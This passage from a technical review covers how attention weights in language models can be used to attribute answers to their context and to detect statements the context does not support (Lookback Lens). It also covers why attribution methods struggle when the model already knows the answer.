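The coefficients $\theta_h$ start out equal, which is the same as averaging. Training then adjusts them until the scores predict the effects of random deletions. With 2,000 training texts and 32 deletions for each, this takes about as much computation as running the model 64,000 times. Scoring a new text requires no deletions and takes less than half the time of a single run.

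On Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, the learned combination did about as well as a ContextCite-style formula fitted separately to each text using many deletions. It consistently beat averaged attention and gradients, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention was again poor. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about the shortest field goal in a football game and listed the three distances, "27", "21" and "25". Averaged attention scored an apparently arbitrary token highest, while one head in layer 19 attended to the three distances.

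Researchers also used the learned scores to choose which passages to keep for 4,000 questions that each required two documents. This improved the model's answers more than choosing passages by averaged attention or by a formula based on 32 deletions.

These results are the best evidence that attention weights can reveal what a language model relies on. But a heatmap alone is not enough, because it took thousands of deletions to find out which heads to trust. The coefficients describe a correlation, so a head with a large coefficient may only be active alongside the heads that affect the output. The formula also leaves out interactions between tokens, as the paper acknowledges. Finally, attention relates to every word the model might generate next. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both, whichever word it generates.

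Coefficients have to be learned separately for each model, and *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) suggests a reason for caution when comparing models by their attention. It measures how similarly deleting text from a passage affects different models' answers to yes-or-no questions about it. Median agreement between models was 0.451 for deleting sentences and only 0.168 for deleting single words, while agreement between their averaged attention hardly changed. Deleting a sentence changed the models' internal vectors by similar amounts (an $r^2$ of 0.86), but whether the change favoured "yes" or "no" was much less consistent across models (0.20). Attention weights have no sign, so they could not have shown this disagreement.

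### Detecting unsupported statements

In *Lookback Lens*, Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2-7B-Chat summarise 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions from documents that contained the answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o marked the parts of the responses that the documents did not support. About half the summaries and a third of the answers contained errors. For each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the researchers computed the ratio of average attention on the prompt to average attention on the response so far. They then trained a simple classifier to recognise the unsupported parts from these ratios.

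The table compares it with a classifier trained on the model's hidden states in layer 28 and with an existing model that judges whether one text follows from another. The two classifiers were trained on one task and tested on the other. The scores are areas under the ROC curve, where 50 is chance and 100 means perfect separation of supported from unsupported text.

| Detector | Marked passages, summaries | Marked passages, answers | Eight-token windows, summaries | Eight-token windows, answers |
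|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | 85.3 | 82.0 | 66.1 | 66.0 |
| Hidden states | 83.6 | 84.7 | 57.7 | 58.8 |
| Existing entailment model | 76.6 | 58.6 | 57.1 | 61.8 |

With passages whose boundaries were already marked, the ratios did about as well as the hidden states. In ordinary use nobody knows where an error begins, so a detector has to examine short windows of text. On these windows, the ratios did better than the alternatives across tasks, but their score of 66 was still modest. Within a single task, the hidden states did much better, scoring about 97 compared with 85 to 87 for the ratios. Attention seems to carry less information about errors than hidden states do, but more of that information holds across tasks.

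More attention to the document went with fewer errors for some heads and more errors for others. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the second group may keep the response consistent with itself, which requires attending to what the model has already written. A classifier that used the 100 most influential heads of both kinds scored 82.8 on marked passages in summaries, compared with 75.4 for the 100 most positive heads and 74.4 for the 100 most negative. Adding up attention to the document over all heads would let these opposite signals cancel, so a model's total share of attention on its context is a poor predictor of error.

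How well detectors transfer varies with the task and the model. *AggTruth* (2025) also finds that attention-based detectors tend to transfer between tasks better than those based on hidden states, but it reports a substantial drop for Lookback Lens on summaries. When Chuang and colleagues matched up the heads by regression and applied the 7B model's classifier to the 13B version, scores on marked passages fell from about 84 to between 73.5 and 78.2.

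The classifier can also improve a model's output. Chuang and colleagues generated eight candidate continuations at a time and kept the one that the classifier rated most likely to be supported. On another set of news articles, this raised the share of correct summaries from 49.0% to 58.6%. The method selects among texts without changing the attention weights. Changing the weights directly has been less successful. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* reports that moving 16% to 24% of the attention towards function tokens such as commas brought no improvement in three of four models and had a net effect of about zero in the fourth. Moving attention towards a relevant passage might work better, but a weight can predict an error without causing it.

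These detection results don't measure context reliance, because the labels only show whether the document supports a statement. A model can write a supported sentence from memory, or rely heavily on a document and misread it. Nobody deleted the document to check whether the statement depended on it.

### When the model already knows the answer

Facts the model learned in training also make deletion tests harder to interpret. Like a redundant passage, a learned fact can let the model give the same answer after a passage is deleted, but it is itself hard to remove.

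Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that agreement between an answer and a retrieved document is weak evidence that the document produced the answer. They compare a model's internal states with and without the document, and find differences that depend on whether the document was in the training data. Their method detects signs of earlier exposure to the document, but does not establish which source the model used for a particular answer.

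Attribution scores also don't reliably show whether an answer came from the context. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) tests several methods on Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B. ContextCite best predicted the effects of random deletions. But when researchers used the scores to distinguish knowledge supplied by the context from knowledge already in the model's weights, every method performed at about chance level. A passage can raise the probability of an answer already stored in the weights, so a high score doesn't mean the passage was the only source.

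One way to test whether an answer came from the document or from the model's memory is to replace the passage with a version that contradicts that memory. If the model would otherwise answer that Gus Trikonis directed a certain film, and the document names David Nutter instead, an answer of "Nutter" almost certainly came from the document. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) measures how far competing context shifts the distribution of a model's answers. It also calls for better indicators of when a model has used its context successfully.

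The wording of the question also matters. In the film example from *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), "Nutter" is the right response to a question that begins "Based on this document", and "Trikonis" is right if the question asks for the model's own knowledge. So the same passage can have a large effect under the first instruction and should have almost none under the second. A test with contradictory text also creates a conflict that was absent with the original document. A model that follows the document when it contradicts the model's memory may still have answered from memory when the two agreed.

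A fixed set of heads may also be unreliable when the prompt conflicts with what the model learned in training. Earlier research had identified "context heads", which favour information in the prompt, and "memory heads", which favour information from training. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), a 2025 study by Li and colleagues found that these heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes only slightly. Coefficients learned from ordinary documents may therefore give wrong results when a document contradicts what the model learned, and researchers would need to run new deletion tests on such documents before trusting the coefficients for them.
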